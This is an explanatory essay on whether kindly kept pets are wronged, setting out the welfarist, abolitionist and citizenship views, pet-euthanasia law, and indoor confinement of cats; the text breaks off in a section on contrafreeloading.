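# Are well-kept pets wronged? The debate in animal ethics and the comparison with humans under a superintelligence

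## What it means to say that a well-kept animal is wronged

Animal ethics asks how humans ought to treat other animals. Much of it concerns farms and laboratories, where the suffering is plain to see, but the dispute over pets is about animals that live well. Some philosophers hold that keeping such an animal wrongs it, however kind its owner is. Others answer that a good life is enough, or that people should make the animal a full member of a shared society. Pet keeping is very common. *Pets, Power and Legitimacy* (Healey and Pepper, 2025) cites figures showing that more than half of the world's people live with a pet, and that the United Kingdom has 21.4 million dogs and cats, compared with 14.4 million children. The dispute also bears on humans, since a superintelligence (an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every domain) might keep people much as people keep dogs.

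*The ethics of pets* (Salkeld, 2024) describes the life of Ruby, the author's golden retriever, as one of play, food and affection. Salkeld had studied animal ethics and saw nothing wrong with keeping Ruby until he heard a podcast with Gary Francione, an American legal scholar who wants to end all use and ownership of animals, including pets. By then the family had spent hours and thousands of dollars on her. Her case raises the question of what anyone could object to on behalf of a dog who is treated so well.

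The alleged wrong to a well-kept pet lies in people's control over its life, rather than in hunger, pain or neglect. People decide where it sleeps, what it eats, when it may relieve itself, whether it has young and whether it lives. Ruby's family may make all these decisions for her good, but she still has no say in who makes them, and generations of breeders have left her poorly equipped to manage alone.

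Ruby is a pet, or companion animal: a domesticated animal that people keep mainly for company. Domestication means breeding a population over generations so that it lives with people and serves their purposes. A hand-reared crow is therefore tame but not domesticated, and a retriever is still domesticated even if it bites people. Biologists still disagree about the definition. Kohl (2025), in *Domestication is adaptive evolution in response to human use*, counts any population that evolves to be more useful to humans, whether or not anyone breeds it on purpose. He objects to a rival definition on which bed bugs and house sparrows are domesticated and broiler chickens are not. *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept* uses a broader definition, which includes every organism that evolves in response to human activity. Deliberate breeding is the useful sense for the ethics, because nobody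 is responsible for creating an animal like the house sparrow, which nobody set out to make.

### Three questions about one dog

The easiest question is whether Ruby suffers. Suffering is one part of her welfare, which is how well her life goes for her. A run on the beach is good for the dog, while a glossy coat that wins rosettes may be good for a breeder. An animal can be free of suffering and still have less welfare than it might, depending on what welfare consists in. *The Moral Status of Animals*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that hedonists count only pleasure and pain. They would find little missing from the life of a dog that dozes happily in a flat all day. Other philosophers think a good life also includes things like freedom, friendship or play, and they might find a good deal missing even if the dog never minds.

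Whether anyone wrongs Ruby is a different question. Harming someone means making their life go worse, while wronging them means failing to give them what one owes them. A man who kicks his dog does both, but either can happen alone. A careful driver who hits a dog that bolts into the road harms it badly but does not wrong it. To illustrate wronging without harm, Skillen, in *Wronging the Ignorant and the Dumb*, imagines an aunt who gives your stepfather £40 to take you and your stepsister to London for a meal and a show. He secretly takes your stepsister's classmate instead of you, and you never find out. You don't suffer, but you do lose an evening out, which could be considered a harm. A clearer example is a neighbour who spies on you through the window and never gets caught.

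Some philosophers have denied that people can wrong a dog at all. Tom Regan, the American philosopher who did most to develop the idea of animal rights, called these indirect duty views and argued against them in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1985). On such views, a neighbour who kicks your dog wrongs you, by upsetting you or damaging your property, but no more wrongs the dog than he would wrong your car by smashing its windshield. Regan replied that a torturer wrongs a small child directly, although the child has no sense of justice and can make no agreements, and that nobody who accepts this can consistently deny that people can wrong a dog directly. The main parties to the dispute over pets all accept that dogs can be wronged in this way.

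They do not have to accept that an animal can be wronged without being harmed. *On Respecting Animals, or Can Animals be Wronged Without Being Harmed?* (2019) starts with ways of wronging people that do not affect their welfare: invading their privacy unnoticed, ridiculing them behind their back, or overriding their decision in their best interest. It then considers demeaning but harmless treatment of an animal, such as when a host dresses the dog as a clown to amuse the guests while the dog wags its tail. It concludes that such treatment does not directly wrong the animal. If that is right, a critic of Ruby's family has to show that Ruby's life is worse for her than it seems. A critic who rejects the conclusion has to explain what people owe a dog besides a good life.

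Healey and Pepper make both kinds of complaint, one about authority and two about harm. The first concerns what can justify power over another. Parents may enjoy parenting, but only the child's interests can justify their authority over the child. In the same way, they argue, a wish for company cannot justify authority over a dog. This complaint, if it is sound, holds however the authority affects the animal. Their first complaint about harm is that control over one's own body and surroundings is itself part of an animal's welfare, so a life under someone else's direction lacks something. The second is that an animal that depends on one household for everything is at serious risk if that household turns out to be careless or cruel.

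One reply is that Ruby needs looking after, so the power serves her interests. Healey and Pepper answer with a story about a woman who pushes a child into a pond because she craves directing the rescue. Only she knows how to organise it. The bystanders ought to obey her, since the child will otherwise drown, but she has no rightful claim to the power, because she created the need for it. Healey and Pepper say that humans likewise created the dog's need for an owner. Ruby's family did not create that need themselves, since domestication began thousands of years ago. But Healey and Pepper compare pet owners to men of the early nineteenth century, who did not invent the subjection of women but kept it going. The comparison fits a family that buys a puppy from a breeder better than one that takes in a stray.

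The remaining question is whether it was wrong for the breeder to bring Ruby into existence. The critic now faces the non-identity problem, which is the puzzle of how an act can wrong someone who would not have existed without it and whose life is worth living. If the breeder had paired other dogs, or the same dogs a month later, a different puppy would have been born, so Ruby's only alternative to a dependent life was never existing. Bramble gives a human example in *Welfarism*. Serious action on climate change would alter when people conceive their children, and so which children they have, which makes it hard to say that inaction is worse for the people who will live with its results.

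Deciding whether it is wrong to breed pets does not settle whether it is wrong to keep them. Someone may think that the breeder did wrong but that giving Ruby a home is right now that she exists. Salkeld comes close to this position when he recommends shelters over breeders.

### What a contented animal might lack

Several terms in the debate name things an animal can lack while feeling well. One is self-determination, which is control over the course of one's own life. A dog has a little of it when it picks the path on a walk, and less when its owner yanks the lead. The political theorist Alasdair Cochrane denies that animals have any interest in self-determination for its own sake, because they cannot reflect on and revise a plan of life. Healey and Pepper reply with an argument from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin. Adults have a right to decide whether to eat a third chocolate bar, although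 the decision may do them no good and has little to do with any plan of life. On this view, control over one's own experience matters in itself, and dogs have experiences too. The example shows that the right does not depend on choosing wisely, but a defender of Cochrane could still say that only creatures capable of life plans have such rights.

An individual is dominated when someone else has the power to interfere in its choices and it has no control over that power, even if the power is never used. Ruby's owners could have her put down tomorrow. They won't, but on the philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, their good will does not make her free. Allen and von Essen's *Neo-Republicanism as a Route to Animal Non-Domination* therefore argues for liberating animals from human domination rather than from humans as such.

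A natural way to find out whether an animal minds something is to watch what it does. A dog cannot give informed consent, because that requires understanding what someone is proposing, but it can assent, which means showing through its behaviour that it is willing to take part. For example, a dog assents to a walk when it pushes its head into the harness, while a cat that backs out of its carrier does not assent to the vet visit.

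An animal's assent is weaker evidence than it looks, though, if it reflects an adaptive preference, one formed to fit restricted options. A dog that has spent years behind a fence may stay put when someone leaves the gate open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives a human parallel in which a young man raised in a monastery chooses to remain a monk because he has no conception of the other lives on offer. The problem is greater with domesticated animals because people have bred them for docility over thousands of years. A dog with a violent owner may want to please him when it would be better off running away.

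### From suffering to politics

The modern debate began with arguments about suffering. Peter Singer, the Australian philosopher who published *Animal Liberation* in 1975, is a utilitarian, which means he holds that the right act is the one with the best total outcome for everyone it affects. Equal suffering counts equally, whatever the species. Forrest (2019), in *The Othering of Pets*, explains this with Singer's own example of a slap. The same slap hurts a baby more than a horse, so slapping the baby is worse, but a blow that hurt the horse just as much would be just as bad. This approach gives little reason to criticize Ruby's family if she does not suffer. Forrest objects that a family takes on an obligation when it adopts a dog, and that a theory based only on future outcomes gives the past adoption no weight of its own.

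Regan thought Singer was wrong to place value in an animal's experiences rather than in the animal itself. He wrote that utilitarians treat an individual like a cup, which has no value itself, though the sweetness or bitterness of the liquid in it matters. In Regan's view, any animal that is the subject of a life, with desires, beliefs, memories and a welfare that matters to it, has inherent value equal to that of every other such individual. It therefore has a right to respect, which forbids others to treat it as a resource. Giving a veal calf more space, some straw and a few companions would not remove the basic wrong, he argued, because the farmer would still be raising it as a thing to use.

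This directly supports a complaint on behalf of an animal that people treat kindly, but it is less clear how far it applies to Ruby. The goals Regan listed for his movement in 1985 concern science, commercial farming, and hunting and trapping, not pets. Forrest doubts that owning a pet necessarily violates its rights.

Singer and Regan both start from the animal's own nature, asking whether it can suffer or has a life of its own to care about. Later writers asked about its relationship to people. Clare Palmer, whose work Forrest builds on, argues that humans have duties to assist domesticated animals, as well as not to harm them, because humans made them dependent and vulnerable. On this view, a household has a duty to feed its hungry retriever but not a hungry coyote at the fence.

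In their 2011 book *Zoopolis*, Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka extend the argument to politics. They grant every sentient animal the same basic rights, such as rights against being killed or confined, and then add rights that depend on the animal's relationship with humans. Wild animals get sovereignty over their territory. Animals that live in towns without being kept, such as squirrels and raccoons, get secure residence. Domesticated animals get citizenship. Bailey's (2013) review of the book, also titled *Zoopolis*, describes this as a turn from applied ethics, which mostly concerns individual responsibility, to questions that a political community has to settle together. Dogs cannot vote, so the proposal relies on the idea of dependent agency from disability theory, which means acting on one's own preferences with the help of others who interpret and support them. For example, a dog that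 cannot open the back door can whine to go out, and someone who recognizes the whine can open it.

### Two senses of welfarism, and the main positions

The word "welfarism" is confusing because animal advocates and value theorists use it differently. Among advocates, it means improving the treatment of animals while permitting their use. Francione's *A Short Essay on the Meaning of “New Welfarism”*, published by The Abolitionist Approach, describes the classical form as holding that using animals is acceptable so long as people try to do it humanely. In value theory, welfarism is the view that only welfare matters. On Bramble's definition, how good one possible world is compared with another depends entirely on how the individuals in it are faring.

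A person can hold either view without the other. A value theorist who became convinced that pet-keeping causes more misery than happiness would want it to stop. A campaigner for bigger rabbit hutches may well think that justice or beauty matters for its own sake. Even this division is a simplification, because TABLE, which publishes explainers on debates about food, lists five overlapping uses of the word.

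In the dispute over pets, the relevant sense of "wronged" is the advocates' sense. Welfarists hold that keeping an animal is permissible if its life goes well enough for it. They think people must change how they treat animals whose lives fall short of this, such as a dog that spends ten hours a day alone.

Francione and his co-author Anna Charlton defend the abolitionist view that animals have a right not to be property or resources, and that domestication should therefore end. They think people should care for the dogs already alive but breed no more of them.

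On the citizenship view, humans owe domesticated animals full membership in a shared society. Ownership should end, but Ruby's descendants could keep living with people, on terms that the dogs help to set.

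## Six rescued dogs and the argument that pets should not exist

Gary Francione and Anna Charlton, law professors at Rutgers University, share their home with six rescued dogs. One was born in a rescue for pregnant dogs, and the others came from sad situations, some involving severe abuse. Francione and Charlton love these dogs but think none of them should ever have existed. Francione and Charlton (2016) noted in *Essay on Domestication and Pet Ownership* that their essay on the subject in the magazine Aeon caused quite a bit of controversy.

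Francione and Charlton have two arguments, which are easy to confuse because both conclude that people should stop breeding domesticated animals. One is about property, and the other is about what breeding has done to dogs. They mean the second to hold even if property law changed completely.

### The argument from property

The property argument runs as follows:

1. Whoever owns an animal may value its interests as little as they like, even at zero.
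2. If an animal matters morally, nobody may have that power over its interests.
3. Dogs matter morally.
4. Therefore nobody may own a dog.

In a 2021 essay for The Philosopher, Francione compares a dog with a mobile phone. You can buy your phone a case and charge it carefully, or neglect it and throw it away. Likewise, you can give your dog the best food and a place in the house, or keep it outside on the cheapest food you can find and never show it affection. The argument therefore applies even to a well-loved retriever like Ruby, because her owners happen to value her highly and the law lets them change their minds.

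An owner's most extreme power is to have a healthy pet killed. Pets are personal property in all fifty American states. *Detailed Discussion of Animal Euthanasia* (Kleinfeldt, 2017) describes two common reasons for killing them other than mercy. In "economic euthanasia", the owner cannot or will not pay for the animal's keep or treatment. In "convenience euthanasia", the owner no longer wants the trouble, perhaps because a cute puppy has grown into a large dog. Kleinfeldt reports that no state makes owners justify the decision. A Missouri regulation allows a dog or cat to be killed at its owner's request with no holding period.

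English owners have much the same freedom. Spark (2015) explains in *Analysing the Arguments For and Against Legal Liability For Killing an Animal* that the cruelty laws forbid unnecessary suffering, and that death does not count as suffering. In the Scottish case of Patchett v. Macdougall, the court accepted that a man had shot a dog wantonly and unreasonably, but he was not guilty of cruelty because nobody had proved that the dog suffered before it died. The judges suggested that he would have been guilty of malicious mischief, an offence against property. The dog's status as property thus gave its life some protection from strangers, but an owner can consent to the killing. Spark argues that the Animal Welfare Act 2006 did not change this.

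British vets can refuse to kill a healthy animal unless a statutory duty of the job requires it, according to *Euthanasia of animals*, guidance from the RCVS, which regulates them. A vet who is asked to do so should scan the animal for a microchip, and may ask whether a shelter or another person would take it. But a vet who objects for reasons of conscience should try to direct the client to a colleague, so a determined owner will probably succeed in having the animal killed.

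German owners have less freedom. Anyone who kills a vertebrate there without a reasonable cause faces a fine or up to three years in prison, and economic reasons alone are not enough, according to *Der Straftatbestand der Tierquälerei* (2026), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service. But Germans still buy and sell dogs. German law gives animals a special status as living beings but applies the rules of property to them, according to the magazine PetBook. In Spain, a 2023 law stops people from having a pet killed for lack of space or money, Euronews (2023) reported. The same rule applies to shelters, according to the Spanish government's guide to the law, *Ley 7/2023*.

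### Does owning a dog make it a thing?

The German and Spanish laws are a problem for premise 1 if it is a claim about ownership as such. Cochrane (2009) explains why in *Ownership and Justice for Animals*, arguing that ownership is a bundle of separate rights and duties that varies from case to case, rather than a single right of total control. Someone who owns a barrel of beer may not simply sell glasses of it to passers-by, and a landowner may not build whatever they like on their land. The legal philosopher A. M. Honoré listed eleven standard elements of ownership, such as the right to possess a thing, the right to use it, the power to transfer it and a duty not to use it harmfully. Legislators can limit or remove some of these elements without ending ownership. For example, Britain bans the production of foie gras, for which farmers force grain down a goose's throat until its liver swells.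 The ban costs farmers money and protects geese that somebody owns.

Cochrane also denies that whatever people own must lack legal rights. Shareholders own corporations, and corporations have rights.

The inference from a dog's legal status to its moral status is even weaker. A judge who treats a dog as a thing does not make its interests morally irrelevant. Francione can hardly think otherwise, since slavery was wrong precisely because enslaved people mattered morally while others owned them. He needs the more modest claim that owning someone means treating them as though they did not matter. Whether that is true of a dog's owner depends on which rights the owner has.

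Francione's best reply is about how the law works in practice. He argues in The Philosopher that once animals are property, courts no longer ask whether a use of animals is necessary, only whether the suffering is necessary for that use, however frivolous. Welfare rules then tend to require what is efficient anyway. Many countries require slaughterhouses to stun large animals before killing them, but this rule saves money, because a conscious cow hanging upside down injures workers and damages the carcass. He thinks that even Britain, Switzerland and Austria, which claim high standards, do not do much better than other countries.

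He could also point to weak enforcement. In 2024, German courts convicted 1,156 people in cases where a breach of the Animal Protection Act was the most serious offence, and only four received an unsuspended prison sentence. A study quoted by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste found that prosecutors drop most complaints about cruelty on farms.

This is a serious charge against farming but a much less convincing one against keeping pets. A rule against killing healthy dogs does not make anyone's business more efficient. Treatment can also improve a good deal while pets are still owned. American shelters killed fifteen million cats and dogs in 1970 and about 1.5 million a year by the time Kleinfeldt wrote, although nobody keeps exact figures.

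Francione and Charlton also answer that if a country took away owners' power to kill healthy dogs, and made everyone treat dogs as a good family does, it would come close to abolishing dogs' status as property. Cochrane might still call what remained ownership, but they would be disagreeing mostly about a word. He thinks it plausible that animals have an interest in staying alive, because they have future pleasures to lose, and he wants breeders and sellers closely monitored. There are also proposals for a status between property and personhood. *Not Quite Property, Not Quite Persons* (Fernandez 2020) recommends moving towards the legal scholar David Favre's idea of animals as "living property". *The Do No Harm Act*, from the No Kill Advocacy Center, an American campaign group, would make it illegal to kill a healthy or treatable pet even when the family asks for it.

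The property argument is therefore a good reason to change the law in Missouri, but not a reason to want a world without dogs.

### If pets had the legal standing of children

Francione and Charlton accept that the property argument would lapse if the law changed enough. (Renaming owners "guardians" would not be enough, they say, if guardians could still have their dogs killed.) In *Pets*, a 2012 essay on The Abolitionist Approach, his website, Francione imagines that dogs and cats are no longer property and have a status close to that of human children. He asks whether it would then be right to go on breeding them, and he answers no. His argument from dependence and servility goes like this:

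1. Breeders have made dogs dependent on people for everything important in their lives, for as long as they live.
2. Breeders have also made dogs compliant and servile, because people like them that way.
3. It is wrong to bring a being into existence in that condition, however well people then treat it.
4. Therefore it is wrong to breed dogs, whatever their legal status.

Of the two arguments, only this one would still apply to a well-kept pet after a thorough reform of the law, and it concerns breeding pets rather than keeping them.

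Some people reply that dogs chose this life, because wolves stayed close to human camps, taking food and giving warning of danger in return. Francione calls this nonsense in *Is the Domestication of Animals Morally Justifiable?*, a later essay on The Abolitionist Approach. He argues that those wolves were free to come and go, and that by accepting scraps they did not agree to have their descendants bred into pugs. He is surely right about that, though a dog's ancestors could not have refused on its behalf either.

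A more natural reply is that small children are just as dependent as dogs, and nobody thinks it wrong to have children. Francione answers that nearly all children become independent adults, whereas a ten-year-old dog needs its owner as much as it did as a puppy. But it is not obvious why this difference should matter so much. If a child has an illness that will kill her before she is ten, her parents will control her whole life, and they do not wrong her by doing so, provided that they decide for her sake. So it can be acceptable to control someone who will never be independent. The abolitionist has to say that the wrong lies in setting out to create a being who will never be independent, which parents do not normally do.

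Francione uses an example to show that he objects to the breeding itself. He imagines that only two dogs are left in the universe, and that he and Charlton must decide whether to let them breed. Even if every future dog were guaranteed a home as loving as the one they provide, he writes, he and Charlton would not hesitate to end pet keeping.

The example removes most of the ordinary reasons for having fewer dogs. There are no crowded shelters or cruel owners, and if the law has already changed, the dogs are not property either. The remaining claim is that a dog's condition is bad enough, or wrong enough, that nobody should create another one. Francione grants that people can make dogs happy "in one sense", and he does not say that the puppies would suffer. Given the non-identity problem, it is therefore hard to say whom breeding the litter would wrong.

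### Ending ownership and ending dogs

Abolitionists want to end the breeding of pets, not to kill animals or turn them loose. Francione encourages people to adopt or foster as many animals as they can responsibly keep, and describes his own dogs as refugees. If breeding stopped, dogs would grow old in good homes, and within a couple of decades none would be left.

Ending the ownership of dogs is different from ending their existence. A country could stop treating dogs as property and still let them have puppies, under guardians with strict duties, or it could sterilise every dog without changing property law. Francione and Charlton nonetheless hold that all domestication would end if people recognised a single right, the right not to be property. That follows only if dogs must be property to live among people, yet in their own thought experiment Francione and Charlton imagine pets with the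 status of children instead. They may doubt that any country will ever manage this, but that practical doubt is a poor reason to say that no dog should exist even under ideal conditions, and they need the argument from dependence to support that claim.

Their proposal also requires people to sterilise animals on a vast scale, which is awkward for anyone who objects to human control over animals' lives. Francione replies that animals have no right to reproduce. If dogs had one, he argues, so would billions of cows, pigs and chickens, and a vegan world that respected it would soon be overrun. This shows that people could not let every domesticated animal breed without limit, but dogs could still have an interest in having young, and a few litters might not be wrong where good homes were waiting.

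Francione also rejects the idea that the loss of dogs would matter for biological diversity. He says that humans made these animals by selective breeding, and that people who care about diversity should protect their wild relatives. A species cannot suffer a loss, so the extinction of dogs would not make any dog worse off, though the last few might be lonely with no other dogs to play with.

### The comparison with slavery

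Francione and Charlton say that domesticated animals are truly "animal slaves", and they use the comparison differently in each argument. In the property argument, they compare two legal institutions. Britain and the United States had many laws that regulated slavery. These laws mattered only when a slave's interests conflicted with the owner's, and slavery could not have survived unless owners almost always won. Francione and Charlton think that animal welfare laws fail for the same reason.

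They have a point about industries that cannot operate without overriding the animal's interests. A chicken farm would close if it could not kill chickens. But a ban on killing healthy dogs would leave pet keeping much as it is, because hardly anyone's reasons for keeping a dog depend on being allowed to kill it.

A common objection is that slavery wronged people who could run their own lives, which dogs cannot do. Cochrane holds that an interest in freedom depends on having a plan of life. He compares a pet with a toddler, and a parent does not wrong a toddler by putting up a stair-gate. The philosopher Richard Chappell, in *Pets and Slavery* (2016), also says slavery is wrong because of what it does to rationally autonomous beings.

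Francione answers by imagining two people. Mary is a brilliant mathematician. Fred has late-stage dementia and cannot think beyond the next second, but he enjoys every second. A university that needs a mathematics teacher should hire Mary, but nobody may take Fred's organs to save other patients. So the right not to be used merely as a resource cannot depend on having plans.

This is persuasive about killing, but it helps the abolitionist much less on control. Other people decide where Fred lives, what he eats and when he goes out, and will do so until he dies. Nobody would call him a slave for that, as long as they decide for his benefit. A dog with the same rights as Fred would be safe from euthanasia for convenience but could still spend its life in somebody's home.

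The comparison with slavery is even less help in showing that dogs should die out. The remedy for slavery was to free the slaves and make them full and equal citizens, and no decent person thought that they should have no children. Donaldson and Kymlicka conclude that domesticated animals are owed membership too. Francione replies in the later essay on The Abolitionist Approach that he only meant to point out a factual similarity, that slaves and animals are both property that exists for the benefit of others. He argues that a slave who is no longer legally property can live an autonomous life, while a dog in the same position is still an animal that breeders have made submissive and dependent. He is appalled by the suggestion that slavery changed Africans in the way that domestication changed wolves. This is a fair reply, but it means that his case for letting dogs die out rests on how they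 differ from slaves.

### "Natural" and "normal"

Francione also writes that the relationship between people and their pets can never be "natural" or "normal". Taken literally, this does not count against pets, since vaccination and the vegan diet he feeds his dogs are not natural either.

He may mean that dogs do not fit anywhere. He describes them as stuck between the human and nonhuman worlds, at risk from surroundings they do not really understand. That would be bad for them, but how true it is depends on the surroundings. Traffic on a motorway endangers a dog because the dog does not understand it, but a dog in a quiet house with people it has known for years seems to understand what it needs to. The loving homes in the example of the last two dogs would presumably be like that.

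In one passage of the later essay, Francione makes the point without the word "natural", saying that the relationship exists only because of an institution that is "inherently problematic". This is an improvement, but he still has to say what is wrong with the institution, and his answer is again that it produces dependent and servile animals.

### Would the argument condemn human dependence too?

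Some people with severe disabilities depend on others for their whole lives. If it is wrong to create a being who will always be dependent, it seems wrong for parents to knowingly have such a child. Most people would find that conclusion repugnant. Donaldson and Kymlicka raise an objection of this kind. Francione and Charlton answer in part that dependent humans keep basic rights they can assert if the dependence becomes harmful.

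Their better answer is that people breed dogs to depend on owners, whereas societies try to prevent dependence in humans and spend a great deal to help disabled people be as independent as they wish. Francione asks us to suppose that scientists could create people who were permanently dependent, had no families to care about them, and served as companions or did odd jobs around the house. Almost everyone would reject this. He argues that anyone who accepts breeding pets has to explain why it is different or admit to favouring their own species.

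This is the abolitionist's strongest argument, partly because treating pets kindly does not seem to answer it. Finding affectionate homes for all of them would not excuse a company that produced docile human companions. But we might react this way because the victims in the example have no families, have to work, and have been deprived of abilities that humans usually have. A puppy has a dog's ordinary abilities, and Ruby does not have to work.

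Suppose, then, that a couple conceive a child who they know will always need care. They want a child to love, and they make sure that she will have good care after they die. Few people would say that they had done something like the scientists. Yet they too knowingly created someone who will be dependent for life, so that cannot be enough to make the scientists' conduct wrong. The difference seems to be that the scientists' purpose is to make someone helpless and obedient for others' convenience.

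If so, premise 3 should be that it is wrong to create a dependent and servile being *in order to* use it. That still condemns much dog breeding, including breeding puppies to sell to people who want an obedient companion, but it does not obviously condemn every litter. Someone might let the last two dogs mate because the dogs wanted to, or because their puppies would enjoy being alive. Francione would presumably still object, and he would then have to defend the claim that a dog's dependence is bad in itself, even for a dog that has everything it wants.

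## An indoor cat and the view that a good life is enough

Molly is an imaginary cat who lives as millions of real cats do. She is four years old, healthy and neutered, and she has never been outdoors. She eats well, sleeps on the radiator, chases a toy on a string in the evenings and shows no sign of distress. She would be typical in Canada, where 56% of pet cats live indoors and 28% roam unsupervised at least some of the time, according to a 2017 report cited in *Perspectives of Canadian and American Cat Owners*. *Uncontrolled Outdoor Access for Cats* (Tan, Stellato and Niel, 2020) cites a study in which 95% of owners in New Zealand let their cats out, so Molly would be unusual there.

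If welfarists are right, nobody wrongs Molly by keeping her, so long as her life goes well for her.

### Chappell's two conditions

Chappell thinks people are justified in having power over a pet if its life is clearly good overall and is the best life realistically available to it. He believes many pets meet both conditions. Healey had complained that owners tie dogs to lampposts, and Chappell replies that he would much rather be reincarnated as a well-kept pet than as a starving stray full of parasites, even if the pet had to spend a minute tied to a lamppost.

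He also objects to the abolitionist view that Molly should never have existed. He says a theory is mistaken if it gives an animal a right that works against the animal's own interests, and he compares such a right to a human right not to be exposed to oxygen without express consent. He thinks abolitionists come to see non-existence as an ideal because they dwell on what is bad in a pet's life and neglect what is good.

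This argument is persuasive about Molly's existence, but not about the pet trade. Many kittens have much worse lives than hers, and breeding more happy cats probably also leads to more abandoned ones. Chappell can accept both points, because he argues only against the view that even happy pets should not exist.

His conditions may justify too much, however. When a reader asked whether he would accept farming animals that had good enough lives, he said he would in principle. He added that the same logic gives no intrinsic objection to humanely farming extra humans for their organs. He thinks people are right to find that idea appalling, because their revulsion helps protect everyone from mistreatment. But most people would say the farm wronged the humans in it, even if it put nobody else at risk. If they are right, either a good life is not always enough, or humans differ from cats in some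 way that matters.

A good life can also include an unjustified restriction. A boy may have a happy childhood in the best home available to him, but his parents would still wrong him if they locked him in his room every Sunday for no reason. Chappell could answer that the boy did not have the best life available, because a home without the locked door would have been better. But then he should compare Molly with a cat that has the same flat, food and owner and can also go outside, rather than with a starving stray.

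### What Molly would gain and lose outdoors

The main danger outdoors is traffic. In the United Kingdom, road accidents are the second most common cause of death for cats under five, according to *Introducing a Controlled Outdoor Environment Impacts Positively in Cat Welfare*. Tan and colleagues describe a study of 127 cats hit by vehicles. Of these, 16 were dead on arrival at the hospital, 11 died later, and 25 had severe injuries with lasting effects, such as the loss of a limb. Cats that roam also catch more diseases and parasites, get into fights, and come across poisons such as antifreeze.

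Legge, Woinarski and colleagues (2026), in *Discounting multiple benefits of cat containment by reframing them as trade-offs*, cite a survey of 5,383 Australian cat owners, two thirds of whom had lost at least one cat to an accident or other incident while it was roaming. Someone who has kept cats for forty years has had many chances to lose one, so this does not mean that two thirds of roaming cats die this way.

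Staying indoors also has disadvantages for cats. Glanville, Hampton and Sandoe (2025), in *Calling a trade-off a trade-off in arguments for cat confinement*, object to Australian campaigns that tell owners confinement is good for both wildlife and cats. They accept the claim about wildlife but think the campaigns confuse a cat's welfare with its health and safety. They point out that few people would move all wild lions into zoos, although lions live much longer there. Indoor cats get less exercise, are more prone to obesity and urinary disease, and reportedly have more behavioural problems. Researchers who surveyed more than 12,000 Australian owners concluded that most pet cats there did not have the surroundings they needed.

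Glanville and colleagues also compare the space that cats have. Free-ranging female cats have a median home range of 2.5 square kilometres, while an Australian flat is about 130 square metres. This difference is weaker evidence than it seems of how much space Molly needs, because she is fed at home, while a cat that feeds itself has to cover a lot of ground. A Danish study of pet cats that were free to come and go is a better guide. Those cats spent a median of five hours a day away from home.

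The American bioethicist Jessica Pierce has raised similar doubts about pets in general. In her book *Run, Spot, Run* (2016), she treats them as captive animals and worries that many are bored.

Legge and colleagues reply that a broken leg is a matter of welfare too, because it causes distress and stops a cat from doing most of what it likes. They think owners can deal with the drawbacks of indoor life through play, toys, scratching posts and walks on a leash. The Australian Veterinary Association, the RSPCA and People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals all support keeping cats indoors on welfare grounds. But Legge and colleagues concede that reviews of the question tend to conclude that the answer depends on the circumstances.

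The evidence is too weak to say more. Most of it compares cats whose owners chose to keep them in with cats whose owners chose to let them out, and those owners probably differ in other ways. Tan and colleagues knew of no research measuring how outdoor access affects cats' natural behaviour and the welfare that might depend on it. Some owners can avoid the choice by fencing a garden or enclosing a balcony, and *Introducing a Controlled Outdoor Environment Impacts Positively in Cat Welfare* reports that such a space improved cats' welfare. If Molly's owner could easily provide one and does not, Molly's life is good but does not meet Chappell's condition about the best available life.

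Other animals have welfare too. Legge and colleagues cite figures showing that roaming pet cats kill over 300 million native animals a year in Australia, and a wounded bird suffers much more than a bored cat. A welfarist therefore has a strong reason to keep cats indoors where wildlife is vulnerable, even if the cats would be happier outside. This reason appears to conflict with Healey and Pepper's view that only the interests of the individual under power can justify that power. But people do not wrong a would-be killer by stopping them from killing. A critic can still ask why anyone brought a small predator to live among these birds. Glanville and colleagues and Legge and colleagues agree that having no cat would be better for the wildlife.

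### Cochrane on what freedom is good for

Molly does not try to get out, so it is unclear whether she loses anything by being unable to leave. Cochrane (2009) argues in *Do Animals Have an Interest in Liberty?* that freedom is good for most animals only because of what it brings them, such as exercise or relief from boredom. On this view, keeping Molly indoors does not harm her if she has those things there.

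Cochrane thinks freedom matters more deeply to humans. In the film *The Truman Show*, Truman Burbank has a pleasant life with good friends and a loving wife, but he does not know that they are actors and that his life is a television programme. Cochrane also imagines a woman raised as a slave who wants above all to serve her master. Neither is unhappy and both get what they want, yet most people think they would be better off free.

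Cochrane argues that Truman and the slave are autonomous, in that they can form and revise a plan of life, but other people have decided what their lives will be about. Cats want things and act to get them, but they show little sign of asking whether those things are worth wanting. In another of his examples, people breed and train a horse for show-jumping, and others breed and train a child to be a gymnast. Even kind trainers take away the child's chance to choose her own life, a chance the horse never had. On this view, keeping contented humans on a farm would be wrong for a reason that does not apply to keeping a contented cat in a flat.

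Many defenders of animal freedom say that it is good for an animal to live as its species naturally does. Cochrane replies that being a good specimen of one's kind is different from having a good life. A stag that fights a rival is behaving naturally, but it may suffer a painful, life-threatening injury. This distinction is a problem for the part of the case against keeping cats indoors that appeals to natural behaviour. Cochrane agrees that an owner harms a cat by confining it if the cat is frustrated or stressed, but he would deny that a cat that does not miss hunting loses anything by not doing it.

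His view is still fairly demanding. A hen in a cramped cage has a strong interest in getting out, and he says this interest is just as strong when it is based on her suffering. He also thinks that apes, whales and dolphins may be autonomous, and that as a precaution states should outlaw keeping them. For cats and dogs, though, he wants pet keeping to be better regulated, not abolished.

Autonomy may explain what Truman has lost, but that doesn't show that only autonomous beings can lose something when others control them. *Animals Do Have an Interest in Liberty*, a reply to Cochrane, argues that being capable of agency is enough. Healey and Pepper, who count control itself as part of an animal's welfare, take a similar view.

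Suppose a woman with advanced dementia chooses a chair by the window every afternoon. Her carer moves her to another, equally comfortable chair for no reason, and within a minute she is content again. Cochrane's view implies that she has lost only that minute of contentment. Many people will feel that the carer should have left her where she was, even though she can no longer form or revise a plan of life. If they are right, the same may be true of a cat that someone keeps lifting off the radiator.

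### Do animals care about being in control?

Some animals will work for food even when they could have it for free, which biologists call contrafreeloading. Rats, pigeons, pigs and macaques all do it, according to *Contrafreeloading and its influencing factors in budgerigars (Melopsittacus undulatus)* (2025). Captive grizzly bears spent more time opening boxes of food than eating food that lay in front of them. This suggests that some animals want more than just to eat, and that they lose something when an owner simply fills the bowl.

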